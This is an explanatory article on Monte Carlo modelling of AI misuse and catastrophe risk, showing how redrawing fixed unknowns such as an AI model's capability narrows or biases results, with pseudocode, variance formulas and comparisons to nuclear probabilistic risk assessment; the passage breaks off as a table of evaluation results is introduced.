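# Drawing Fixed Unknowns Once or Repeatedly in Monte Carlo Models of AI Harm

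## What a Monte Carlo risk model draws, and how often

A Monte Carlo simulation is a computer program that draws random values for uncertain quantities, calculates a result from them, and repeats this many thousands of times, collecting the results. Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, describe the standard procedure as sampling the inputs from their probability distributions, solving the system's equations for those inputs, and keeping the output as one sample. In risk assessment, the output is usually damage, such as money lost or people hurt.

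Researchers have recently begun to build Monte Carlo simulations of harm from artificial intelligence. Some of the inputs vary by chance from one attack or accident to the next. Others are single facts that nobody yet knows, such as whether a particular AI model can carry out one step of a cyberattack. A program can draw both kinds from probability distributions, using much the same code. But it must draw them at different points, and if it draws the single facts too often, the range of results can be far too narrow.

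### A small model of AI misuse

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much damage criminals will do in a year by using a certain AI model to break into company networks. The analyst needs the number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success.

The program simulates one year at a time. It first draws the number of attacks, say 93. For each of the 93 attacks, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the attack as a success if that number is below the success chance. It then draws a damage figure for each success and adds up the figures to get the year's loss. Repeating this 10,000 times produces a list of 10,000 losses. The average of the list estimates the mean loss, and the standard deviation measures the spread, or how far a typical year lies from the mean. The share of years with losses above $50 million estimates the chance of losing more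 than that in a year.

Published models have the same structure as the small model above. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, builds misuse models from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through the steps of the attack, and the damage per success. The small model merges the first two. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios.

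### One coin, many tosses

The analyst still needs a value for the success chance, and probably does not know it. A bent coin poses the same problem in a simpler form. It lands heads either 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. How many heads will come up in 100 tosses?

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a coin without knowing its bias. The bias is the same on every toss, but the results vary, and they would still vary if the person knew the bias. A *fixed unknown* is a quantity, like the bias, that has one true value throughout the period or population the model covers but that the analyst does not know. *Chance variation* is the difference between events that would remain even if the analyst knew every fixed unknown.

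Uncertainty about fixed unknowns is called *epistemic*, and uncertainty from chance variation is called *aleatory*. Training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trace the words to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, dice. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines aleatory uncertainty as coming from the randomness of the events themselves, so the analyst cannot reduce it by learning more, and epistemic uncertainty as coming from a lack of knowledge about the system or the model. Similarly, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) attributes aleatory uncertainty to the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty to the person studying it.

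*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if the modeller sees none, so the label depends partly on the modeller. It can also depend on the question. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, an NRC lecture for nuclear risk analysts, gives the example of a crack growing through a weld at a speed that depends on the local copper content. The copper content is chance variation if the question is about a randomly chosen spot, but a fixed unknown if it is about one particular spot, since an inspector could in principle measure it.

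In practice the two kinds usually occur together, with fixed unknowns in the description of the chance variation. Wind loads on a building vary by chance, as Li and colleagues point out, but engineers know the long-term statistics of the wind only from a limited record. Similarly, individual attacks in the misuse model succeed or fail partly by luck, and nobody knows their chance of success.

### Where the line of code stands

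A correct simulation of the bent coin draws a bias, tosses the coin 100 times with that bias, counts the heads, and starts again with a new draw. About half the runs give close to 20 heads, the other half give close to 80, and hardly any give 50.

If the program instead draws a new bias before every toss, some tosses use the 20% coin and others the 80% coin, and over 100 tosses the two roughly cancel. Nearly every run ends close to 50 heads, a result the real coin will almost never produce. The mean is 50 in both programs, but the standard deviation is about 30 heads in the correct one and 5 in this one. This program treats uncertainty about the coin's bias as if it were chance variation between tosses, which averages out over many tosses. Uncertainty about the bias doesn't average out, because every toss uses the same coin.

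This mistake, *redrawing*, is sampling a fixed unknown again for each simulated event or year, or for each place it appears in the model. The NRC lecture also uses a coin of uncertain fairness, and its calculation follows the correct order. It takes one value for the fairness, works out the probability of a given number of heads in the whole series of tosses, and only then averages over the possible values.

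In the misuse model, the success chance plays the part of the coin's bias. Say that criminals make exactly 100 attacks a year, that an average success costs $1 million, and that the success chance is either 2% or 18%, at even odds, depending on whether the AI model can do one difficult step. Here is the program with the error:

```
repeat 10,000 times:                       # one simulated year
    loss = 0
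    repeat 100 times:                      # one attack
        success_chance = pick(0.02, 0.18)  # WRONG: new value per attack
        if random() < success_chance:
            loss = loss + draw_damage()
    record loss
```

And here it is without:

```
repeat 10,000 times:                       # one simulated year
    success_chance = pick(0.02, 0.18)      # RIGHT: one value per run
    loss = 0
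    repeat 100 times:                      # one attack
        if random() < success_chance:
            loss = loss + draw_damage()
    record loss
```

The programs differ only in the position of one line. In the first, the AI model's ability to do the difficult step can change from one attack to the next, which would not happen with a real AI model whose ability is settled. In the second, each run begins with one complete set of values for the fixed unknowns, called a *simulated world*, and uses it for every attack in that run. This risk model has only one fixed unknown, so its simulated worlds differ only in the success chance. A larger model would draw all its fixed unknowns at the same point. If the model covered ten years and the fixed unknown kept the same value throughout, the line would have to move up again, above the loop over years.

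The mistake is easy to make because nothing in the software prevents it. As Chowdhary and Dupuis observe, most computing methods in this field require a distribution for every uncertain input, whichever kind of uncertainty is involved, and modelers commonly use random variables to represent ignorance even where little justifies them. Checking the average will not expose the error in this small model, because both programs give a mean loss of about $10 million. Li and colleagues complain that many authors in structural reliability still mix the two kinds of uncertainty, although how to treat them is well documented.

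### Three things a result can describe

Nuclear engineers have worked with this distinction for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. They use probabilistic safety assessment (called probabilistic risk assessment in American sources) to identify the sequences of failures that can follow a starting event at a nuclear plant, such as a broken pipe, and to estimate how often each sequence would occur and how much damage it would do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the method into three levels, which deal in turn with damage to the reactor fuel, the release of radioactive material, and the consequences for health and society.

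The same agency says a major advantage of the method is that it gives analysts an explicit framework for uncertainty in their estimates. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* adds that no single number can express the results, and that analysts give the frequency of each outcome as a distribution.

The NRC lecture distinguishes the number of core damage events, which is a matter of chance, from the core damage frequency, which is the underlying rate of such events. It then discusses uncertainty about that rate. An example curve describes what an analyst believes about the rate, not how many accidents will occur. Its median is 4.6 in 100,000 and its 95th percentile is 7.8 in 100,000, so the analyst thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below the first figure and is 95% confident that it is below the second.

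A model of AI harm has the same three layers. The first is the loss in a single year, which depends on both the simulated world and luck within it. The second is the *expected annual loss*, the average loss per year in a given simulated world, which doesn't depend on luck. In the small model, this is 100 attacks times the success chance times $1 million, which gives $2 million in one world and $18 million in the other. The third is the analyst's uncertainty about the expected annual loss, which here means even odds between those two values. Simulating more years doesn't reduce this uncertainty, but finding out whether the AI model can do the difficult step would resolve it.

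People who read a risk estimate can easily mistake uncertainty about a fixed unknown for chance variation from year to year. The correct program above gives roughly a 50% chance that next year's loss will exceed $10 million, because we don't know whether nearly every year will be that bad or hardly any will. A reader who takes the 50% for chance variation will expect a bad year about every other year and might plan to cover the bad years out of the good ones, when there may be no good years to save from.

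Murray and colleagues give two examples of claims that their methodology makes possible. The first gives the probability that annual cyber damages exceed some amount, and the second gives 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Their simulation supports only the second. In each run, it draws one value for every uncertain parameter and then evaluates the model without further randomness, so its output describes uncertainty about the expected annual loss. To support the first claim, it would also need to include random variation between years. A two-loop simulation can show both kinds of uncertainty separately by drawing many sets of parameter values and simulating many years with each set.

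### Why the distinction matters more for AI

How much damage redrawing can do depends on how wide the fixed unknowns are, and event data make them narrow. Nuclear analysts often have a lot of data. The figures in the lecture from the NRC include 214 failures of emergency diesel generators in 75,452 trials, which leaves little doubt about the average chance that such a generator fails when called on. For explosive valves there are 3 failures in 713 trials, and the curve for their failure chance is correspondingly broad. (Even the generator figure is an industry average, and pooling data in this way need not tell an engineer much about the generators at one particular plant.)

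For AI there is often no such count. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) judge uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. They attribute this to three things. Historical data is lacking, outside researchers lack access to the systems, and developers build the systems by fitting enormous numbers of internal values to data instead of designing parts that somebody understands. In late 2025 Murray and colleagues found too few reports of AI-related incidents for robust statistics. They could use historical rates and case studies for attacks without AI, but they turned to expert judgement for the difference that AI makes.

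A typical question asks experts how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to an AI model could develop a certain type of malware, if a certain task is the hardest coding problem the model can solve. The expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. Murray and colleagues state that these ranges express the expert's uncertainty about the quantity, not variation in the quantity itself. An expert who answers "between 2% and 18%" is unsure of a single probability, and does not mean that some attacks have a 2% chance and others 18%. But the range goes into the program as a probability distribution, and a programmer who has not read the question could naturally sample from it once per attack.

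*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review by Kutej and Rass (2026), lists Monte Carlo simulation as a typical tool for aleatory uncertainty and expert elicitation as one for epistemic uncertainty. Models of AI harm commonly combine the two by using expert estimates as inputs to a Monte Carlo simulation.

The ranges for fixed unknowns can be very wide. When Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate the effect of AI on one of their nine scenarios, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than for probabilities, which cannot go above 1. The disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable, so drawing a fixed unknown in the wrong place in the code would hide the most uncertainty for the strongest systems.

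## Calculating what redrawing does to the result

In the small misuse model, redrawing narrowed the spread of losses but did not change the mean. The effect is easier to calculate when the fixed unknown has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year, and each attack needs a certain AI model to perform one step. The analyst has a 10% credence, or degree of belief, that the model can perform it. If it can, each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding; otherwise, every attack fails.

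A program that redraws picks a new answer for each attack. In a typical run, about 10 of the 100 attacks get a capable model, and about 5 of those succeed. The number of successes per year has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The chance of a year with no successes is 0.6%, and the chance of 20 or more is about one in ten million.

A program that draws once uses the same answer for all 100 attacks in a run. In 90% of runs the model can't do the step, so no attack succeeds. In the other 10%, about 50 attacks succeed, nearly always between 35 and 65. The mean is still 5, but the standard deviation is 15.1. The chance of 20 or more successes is 10%, about a million times the chance with the first program.

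Suppose an insurer sets aside enough money to pay for 12 successful attacks a year. According to the redrawn results, the chance that this won't be enough is about 1 in 700, but the analyst's beliefs actually imply a chance of 1 in 10.

Redrawing makes moderate losses look more likely than they are and extreme losses less likely. An *exceedance curve* gives, for each size of loss, the probability that the loss is at least that large. With losses counted in successes instead of money, the redrawn curve gives a 56% chance of at least 5 successes, when the correct figure is 10%. The two curves cross between 8 and 9 successes, and beyond that the redrawn curve is too low. An analyst who looked only at moderate losses could conclude that the redrawing program gave the more cautious estimates.

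### Where the spread comes from

The law of total variance accounts for the gap between 2.2 and 15.1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Write N for the number of successes in a year and p for the success chance in a given simulated world. The law is:

```
Var(N) = E[ Var(N | p) ] + Var( E[N | p] )
```

Here E stands for an average, Var for a variance, and "| p" for "in a world where the success chance is p". The first term is the variance from luck within a world, averaged over the worlds. The second is the variance of the worlds' means.

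The law follows from writing a year's difference from the overall mean as its difference from the mean of its own world plus that world mean's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, within any one world, the chance differences from that world's mean average to zero.

In the example, the world with a capable model has a mean of 50 successes and a variance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. The other world has a mean and a variance of zero. The luck term is therefore 10% of 25, or 2.5. The overall mean is 5, so the two worlds' means are 45 above it and 5 below it, and the second term is 0.1 × 45² + 0.9 × 5² = 225. The total variance is 227.5, which gives a standard deviation of 15.1. Nearly all of the variance comes from not knowing what the AI model can do.

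With redrawing, each attack gets its own draw of the unknown, so the law of total variance applies to one attack at a time. The luck term for one attack is 10% of 0.25, or 0.025. The two possible success chances, 0.5 and 0, lie 0.45 above and 0.05 below their mean of 0.05, which gives a second term of 0.0225. The attacks are now independent, so their variances add, and 100 attacks give 2.5 from luck and 2.25 from the unknown. The total variance is 4.75, so the standard deviation is about 2.2.

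Luck adds 2.5 to the variance in both programs. The unknown adds 225 when the program draws it once for all attacks, but only 2.25 when the program redraws it for each attack. The unknown's contribution grows with the square of the number of attacks when they share a single draw, and in proportion to the number of attacks when each has its own.

### A formula for any number of attacks

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the variance:

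```
Var(N) = n · m(1 − m) · [ 1 + (n − 1) r ]
```

In this formula, n is the number of attacks in a year, m is the average of the success chance p over all the simulated worlds, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attacks in the same year. The correlation r equals the variance of p divided by m(1 − m). If the analyst knows p exactly, r is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary variance for independent attacks. If p can only be 0 or 1, r is 1 and the attacks in a year either all succeed or all fail.

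This is the variance of the beta-binomial distribution, which applies when p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. But the formula holds for any distribution of p. In the example, m is 0.05, the variance of p is 0.0225 and r is 0.47, so the formula again gives 227.5.

Redrawing sets r to zero. With a single attack this makes no difference, because there is no other attack to be correlated with. The difference grows with the number of attacks:

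| Attacks per year | Mean successes | Standard deviation, redrawn | Standard deviation, drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 1,500 |

At 10,000 attacks, the standard deviation from redrawing is about 4% of the mean, while the correct one is still three times the mean. As with the coin, adding more attacks averages out only the luck. A program that redraws will therefore give its most precise-looking results for the most common kinds of attack, even if the analyst knows no more about those than about other kinds.

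### When the unknown is a range

An all-or-nothing ability is an extreme case, and experts more often give a range. Suppose the analyst's belief about the success chance follows the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5% and 90% of its probability between about 0.3% and 14.6%. For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, r is 1/(a + b + 1), which here is 1/21. With 100 attacks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 5.2 when the success chance is drawn once, compared with 2.2 when it is redrawn for each attack.

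Redrawing makes the spread too narrow by a factor of 2.4, and the error is larger in the tails. It lowers the chance of no successes from 16% to 0.6%, and the chance of 20 or more from 2.2% to one in ten million.

These are the same redrawn figures as in the yes-or-no example, and a program with a known 5% success chance would give them too. An attack either succeeds or fails, so if each attack gets its own independent draw, only the average success chance affects the result. Redrawing therefore discards what experts told the analyst about the width of their ranges, except for its effect on the mean.

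The same thing happens with quantities such as damage. Individual attacks do different amounts of damage, and the analyst may also be unsure of the average. *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances* (Alhussain and Oakley, 2017) describes a similar problem in food safety. The amount of faecal contamination in a farm's milk tank varies from one milking to the next, and the analysts had only expert judgement about how those amounts were distributed. For such problems, the paper describes drawing one mean and one variance for the whole population, then using that pair to draw many individual values.

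Suppose the damage from 50 successful attacks varies between them with a standard deviation of $1 million, and the analyst's uncertainty about the average damage also has a standard deviation of $1 million. Drawing the average once gives the total loss a standard deviation of about $50 million, compared with $10 million if a new average is drawn for each attack.

### The chance of at least one success

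For some harms, the important question is whether they happen at all. In the yes-or-no example, the correct chance of at least one successful attack in the year is 10%, but redrawing gives 99.4%. With the beta distribution, the correct chance is 84%, and redrawing again gives 99.4%.

Here redrawing exaggerates the danger. Both programs produce the same average number of successes, but drawing once concentrates them in a few runs and leaves many with none, while redrawing gives almost every run a few.

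In a world with success chance p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This function's graph bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average over several values of p is higher than its value at the average p. Drawing once averages over worlds, which gives 90% of 1 plus 10% of a number very close to zero, or about 90%. Redrawing uses the average success chance instead, which gives 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Redrawing therefore always understates the chance of no successes and overstates the chance of at least one, provided each attack uses the unknown only once.

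### Risk that builds up over years

The same argument applies to years instead of attacks. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of catastrophe is impossible and a 50% chance that its annual probability is 4%. The average annual probability is 2%. The analyst wants to calculate the chance of a catastrophe within 25 years.

Redrawing the yearly risk every year gives 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 39.7%, while drawing it once for the whole period gives half of 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 32.0%.

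To see where the difference comes from, take 10,000 runs of the correct program, 5,000 in each kind of world. In the first year, about 200 of the dangerous worlds have a catastrophe, which is 2% of all the runs. The safe worlds never have one. After 24 years, about 1,877 dangerous worlds and all 5,000 safe ones still haven't had a catastrophe. About 75 of those dangerous worlds have one in the 25th year, which is only 1.1% of the remaining runs.

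The risk for the next year falls as quiet years pass, although it never changes within any single world. The model needs no extra code for this, because runs in dangerous worlds drop out faster, leaving surviving runs that are increasingly likely to be safe. An analyst living through those years should likewise lower their credence in the dangerous world, from 50% to 27% after 24 quiet years.

With redrawing, the risk stays at 2% however many quiet years have passed, as if a coin toss each January decided whether catastrophe was possible that year. Redrawing would suit a hazard that switched on and off at random, but in this example the hazard is the same every year and the analyst doesn't know its value.

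The gap between the two programs grows with the length of the period. For a single year, both give 2%. Over five years, the program that redraws gives 9.6% and the one that draws once gives 9.2%, a difference few people would care about given how rough the inputs are. Over a century, they give 87% and 49%. The correct figure can never pass 50%, because the analyst has a 50% credence that the catastrophe is impossible. The redrawn figure keeps rising towards 100%.

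### One unknown behind two steps of an attack

So far the mean number of successes has come out right in every example, because each attack used the unknown only once. But an attack usually has several steps, and the same ability may be needed for more than one of them. Say an attacker needs the AI model to write working code to get into a network, and then again to take control of it. A modeller could easily write:

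```
step_1_works = random() < draw_ability()
step_2_works = random() < draw_ability()    # WRONG: a second draw of the same unknown
```

In a spreadsheet, the equivalent is to enter the same distribution in two cells. The correct version draws the ability once and uses it for both steps:

```
ability = draw_ability()                    # RIGHT: once, before the loop over attacks
...
step_1_works = random() < ability
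step_2_works = random() < ability
```

Suppose the chance of completing a step is either 0 or 20%, with equal probability, so the mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. If the program draws this chance separately for each of two steps, the chance of completing both averages 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If it draws once and uses the same value for both steps, the chance of completing both is 0 in half the simulated worlds and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the other half, which averages 0.02. Over 100 attacks, redrawing therefore lowers the expected number of successes from two to one.

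The general result comes straight from the definition of variance. Let X be the unknown chance of completing a step, with mean m and standard deviation s. The variance s² equals the average of X² minus m², so:

```
drawn once:    E[X²]    = m² + s²
drawn twice:   E[X₁X₂]  = m²
```

Drawing twice leaves out the s² term, so the mean falls further short as the uncertainty widens. The error also grows with the number of steps that depend on the same ability. With three such steps, the example gives 0.001 instead of 0.004. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the correct mean for two steps can be at most 1/m times the redrawn one. The error reaches this limit when the ability is all-or-nothing. If the analyst has a 10% credence that the AI model can do both steps without fail and a 90% credence that it can do neither, the chance of completing both is 10%, but a program that draws twice gives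 1%.

This mistake is separate from redrawing between attacks. A program that draws a new ability for each attack and uses it for both steps of that attack would calculate the correct mean but the wrong spread.

Sharing an unknown has the opposite effect when an attacker has two routes and needs only one to work. If each route has a 0 or 20% chance of working, as before, and both depend on the same ability, drawing that ability once gives an average probability of 0.18 that at least one route works, while drawing it separately for each route gives 0.19. Redrawing therefore underestimates the chance of completing every step in a chain and overestimates the chance that at least one of several routes works.

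### The nuclear version

Nuclear engineers call the dependence between inputs that share one unknown value the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described it in a 1981 paper on pitfalls in risk calculation. Their analysis is still part of US regulatory practice through NUREG-1855, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (probabilistic risk assessments), published in 2009. As of August 2026, the latest version was the March 2017 revision.

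The typical case is a plant with several similar pumps. Engineers don't have enough data on each pump to estimate its failure rate separately, so they pool the records of all of them. If the pooled estimate is too low, it is too low for every pump. The NRC tells analysts to draw one failure rate from the pooled distribution on each pass of the simulation and use it for all the pumps. Analysts decide which inputs should share a draw by checking which ones come from the same data.

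The guidance's worked example applies figures from Apostolakis and Kaplan to two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve's uncertain failure probability has a mean of 1.5 in 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1.9 in 1,000. If the valves share one unknown failure probability, the system's mean failure probability is 6.0 in a million. If the analyst treats the two valves' probabilities as independent, the result is 2.3 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. The variance is too low by a factor of about 50, so the standard deviation is about seven times too small.

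The correlation is different from a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a flood, disables several components together. Two valves can fail for unrelated reasons and still share an unknown failure rate. The guidance asks analysts to model both, since accounting for one doesn't account for the other. It also warns that the spread can be too narrow even when the related failures never occur in the same accident sequence. In the misuse model, this would happen if half the attackers used one route and half used another, and both routes depended on the same ability. No attack would need that ability twice, so the mean would be right, but an error in the estimate of that ability would still affect all the attackers at once.

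Simplifying a large model can also introduce error. A plant model can contain so many failure combinations that software usually discards any whose estimated frequency is below a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. An estimate that leaves out the correlation may be too low, so the software may discard a combination it should have kept, and drawing the inputs correctly afterwards won't restore it. Pruning unlikely attack paths from a misuse model before running it could cause the same error.

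The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which wrote the companion guidance, looked at several nuclear plant models and found that the correlation generally raised the total core damage frequency by less than 10%. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) gives two reasons why the effect tends to be small. Plants increasingly have their own data for particular groups of components, so fewer inputs share an estimate. The models also already include common-cause failures, which usually add more to the risk than the correlation does. But EPRI notes that the effect can be significant for particular accidents, such as those in which two valves rupture at once.

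EPRI also calculated how the effect depends on the width of the uncertainty. It measures width with an error factor, which for the distributions it used is the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 3, the correlation between two inputs changes the total by less than 10% as long as the combinations containing them make up less than about 18% of the risk. With an error factor of 10, that limit falls to about 2%. If three inputs share the unknown, the limit is about 3% at an error factor of 3.

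The reassuring figure for nuclear plants doesn't apply to AI. Estimates of what an AI model can do are often very uncertain, and one ability may be needed at several steps of most of the attacks in a risk model. EPRI found the largest effects under these conditions.

At its middle level of detail, the US engineering standard that both documents cite requires analysts to account for the correlation in the mean only when it is significant. But the NRC points out that working out whether it is significant can take as much effort as including it, and both organisations prefer the full simulation. Including the correlation is even easier to justify in a small model of AI harm, where it may only mean drawing a variable once and using it twice.

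### When the errors pull in opposite directions

A realistic model can contain several of these effects at once. In the two-step attack example, where the chance of completing each step is 0 or 20%, redrawing can bias the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds in a year in either direction. Redrawing for every step understates each attack's chance of success, which lowers the estimate. Redrawing for every attack raises the estimate because it spreads the successes over too many simulated years.

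With 5 attacks a year, the first effect is stronger, and redrawing gives 4.9% instead of the correct 9.2%. With 100 attacks, the second effect is stronger, and redrawing gives 63% instead of 49%. At about 61 attacks, the two errors cancel and both programs give 46%. A modeller who compared only these percentages at that point would find no problem, although the redrawn mean would still be half what it should be.

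### Which outputs change

The table shows the direction of the error for each kind of output, with figures from the examples above. The rows on successes in a year use the 100 attacks and the 10% credence that the model is capable. The rows on catastrophe use the even odds of no risk or a 4% risk a year.

| Output | Effect of redrawing | Redrawn | Drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attack succeeds, if it uses the unknown once | None | 5% | 5% |
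| Mean successes in a year, if each attack uses the unknown once | None | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of successes in a year | Too low | 2.2 | 15.1 |
| Chance of 20 or more successes | Too low | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| Chance of 5 or more successes | Too high here; depends on the threshold | 56% | 10% |
| Chance of no successes | Too low | 0.6% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one success | Too high | 99.4% | 10% |
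| Chance of catastrophe in the first year | None | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe within 25 years | Too high | 39.7% | 32.0% |
| Risk in year 25, after 24 quiet years | Too high | 2% | 1.1% |
| Mean chance of completing two steps that share an unknown | Too low | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mean chance that at least one of two routes works, if they share an unknown | Too high | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Chance of at least one success, when each attack has two steps that share an unknown | Either way | 4.9% (5 attacks); 63% (100 attacks) | 9.2% (5 attacks); 49% (100 attacks) |

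## Deciding how often each input should be drawn

To decide how often to draw an input, the analyst can ask whether learning its true value in one simulated attack would also reveal its value in the next. If so, the program should draw it once and use that value in both attacks. If the analyst would learn nothing about the next attack, the program should draw it again.

In the small misuse model, both attackers use the same AI model, so an analyst who learned that the first attack had an 18% chance of success would know that the second did too. Knowing that the first victim lost $300,000 would help little in estimating the second victim's loss. The analyst should therefore draw the success chance once, before the loop over attacks, and draw the damage inside the loop, separately for each attack. This reasoning applies to an input's value and not to an attack's outcome, because two attacks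 with the same 18% chance can end differently.

The analyst can ask the same question about two years, two versions of an AI model, or two places in the program that use the same quantity. The program should draw the value once at the widest level across which it stays the same. If knowing the value for one attack would help the analyst predict the value for the next but not settle it, the input mixes a fixed unknown with chance variation, and the program needs a separate draw for each.

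### Typical inputs

The table applies the question to six inputs common in models of AI harm. Most of them need draws at more than one level.

| Input | Once per world | Once per AI model version | Once per year | Once per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | How hard alignment is | Whether this version came out misaligned | – | – |
| Ability to perform a step | How fast abilities grow | This version's chance of completing the step | – | Whether this attempt works |
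| Number of attempts | The average per year | – | This year's count | – |
| Target defences | The average strength | – | Any general improvement since last year | The strength at this target |
| Damage | The average and the spread | – | – | The damage from this success |
| Safeguard used everywhere | How well this type of safeguard works | The share of dangerous requests it blocks | – | Whether it blocks this request |

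Alignment difficulty means how hard it is to build an AI system that reliably does what its developers intend. If alignment is hard for one developer, it is likely to be hard for the others, so a program that simulates 20 developers should not draw a separate difficulty for each. The analyst also needs to define difficulty precisely enough for it to have a true value, for example as the chance that a developer using the best known methods still ends up with a system that pursues goals nobody intended. Kutej and Rass treat vagueness in such definitions as a form of epistemic uncertainty, distinct from ignorance, where the analyst can't give even a plausible range and so has nothing to draw from.

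When every copy of an AI model uses the same safeguard, an analyst can easily make the mistake of redrawing the safeguard's state for each request, because the program checks each request separately. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, or only 10% if someone has published a way around it, and the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has. Attackers can share a published method, so the filter is weakened for all of them or for none. If the program draws the filter's state once per run, about 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests get through in most runs and about 900 in the rest, for an average of 99. If it redraws the state for each request, the average is the same, but close to 99 get through in nearly every run.

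Defences vary between targets, and skill and money vary between attackers, so the model should draw these values inside the loop over attacks. It should draw the average strength of defences outside the loop, because if the analyst has overestimated that average, the error applies to every target in the simulation.

### Splitting an input in two

When a quantity varies by chance around an unknown average, Chowdhary and Dupuis call the two kinds of uncertainty "mingled". The program separates them as in the milk-tank example, with one draw of the average per world and one draw of the damage per success:

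```
repeat 10,000 times:                              # one world
    average_damage = draw_average_damage()        # fixed unknown
    ...
        loss = loss + draw_damage(average_damage) # chance, per success
```

The analyst also has to ask experts separately how much damage varies between attacks and how uncertain they are about the average. An expert who says that an attack does between $100,000 and $10 million of damage might mean that attacks vary this much, or that the average could lie anywhere in this range. A range for individual attacks belongs in the last line of the code, and a range for the average belongs in the line that draws the average.

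The question of whether the AI model can do this step also needs to be split in two. One part is a fact about a particular version of the model and how people use it. The other part is luck, since a model that can do the step may still fail on a given attempt.

Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much an AI model's measured ability depends on its version and how it is used. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in one set of cyberattack tests, under a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Without the limit, it also solved the sixth task on every attempt. AISI also tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where the model has to carry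 out a long attack. The later version solved a range that no AI model had solved before, although both versions had the same name. A program that draws one ability per product name would miss these differences, so "version" in the table has to mean a specific version with a specific token limit and set of tools.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Evaluations, which give an AI model a set of tasks and check the results, can help separate the fixed part from the luck. If researchers run the same version on the same task many times under the same conditions, any difference between the outcomes is due to luck. Success or failure on every attempt points to a fixed fact about what the version can do. If the version succeeds only some of the time, the result of each attempt depends on luck.

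Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, formalise this for AI agents, meaning AI models with software that lets them act. For a given agent and task, the probability of success is fixed but generally unknown. The outcome of each attempt is random, but repeating the attempt doesn't change that probability.

Chance can affect an agent's results even when researchers try to remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, with ten runs per task for each set-up. Half of the set-ups used a temperature of zero, at which a language model should always choose its most likely next token, but results still varied from run to run. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then chose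 slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

One of the set-ups tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success on 88% of tasks and five successes on 0.5%. If each task either always or never succeeded, both figures would be 34.4%. They found 52.9% and 15.5%, so neither assumption fits.

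We can easily calculate where an AI model falls between the two extremes from repeated attempts at the same tasks. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 25 robot-control tasks. The model never solved 3 of them, always solved 15 and had mixed results on 7, for 55 successes in 75 attempts, or 73%. The three attempts at each task form three pairs, which makes 75 pairs in total, and both attempts succeeded in 48 of them, or 64%. We would expect 54%, the square of the overall success rate, if every task had the same chance of success, and 73% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. The observed 64% is about halfway between these two figures, so the correlation r in the earlier variance formula, which measures this position on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.5.

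The next table gives the same calculation for other published counts, all from three attempts per task. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests AI models on repairing software that they can also operate on screen. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tests Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on about 3,000 command-line tasks with scientific software.

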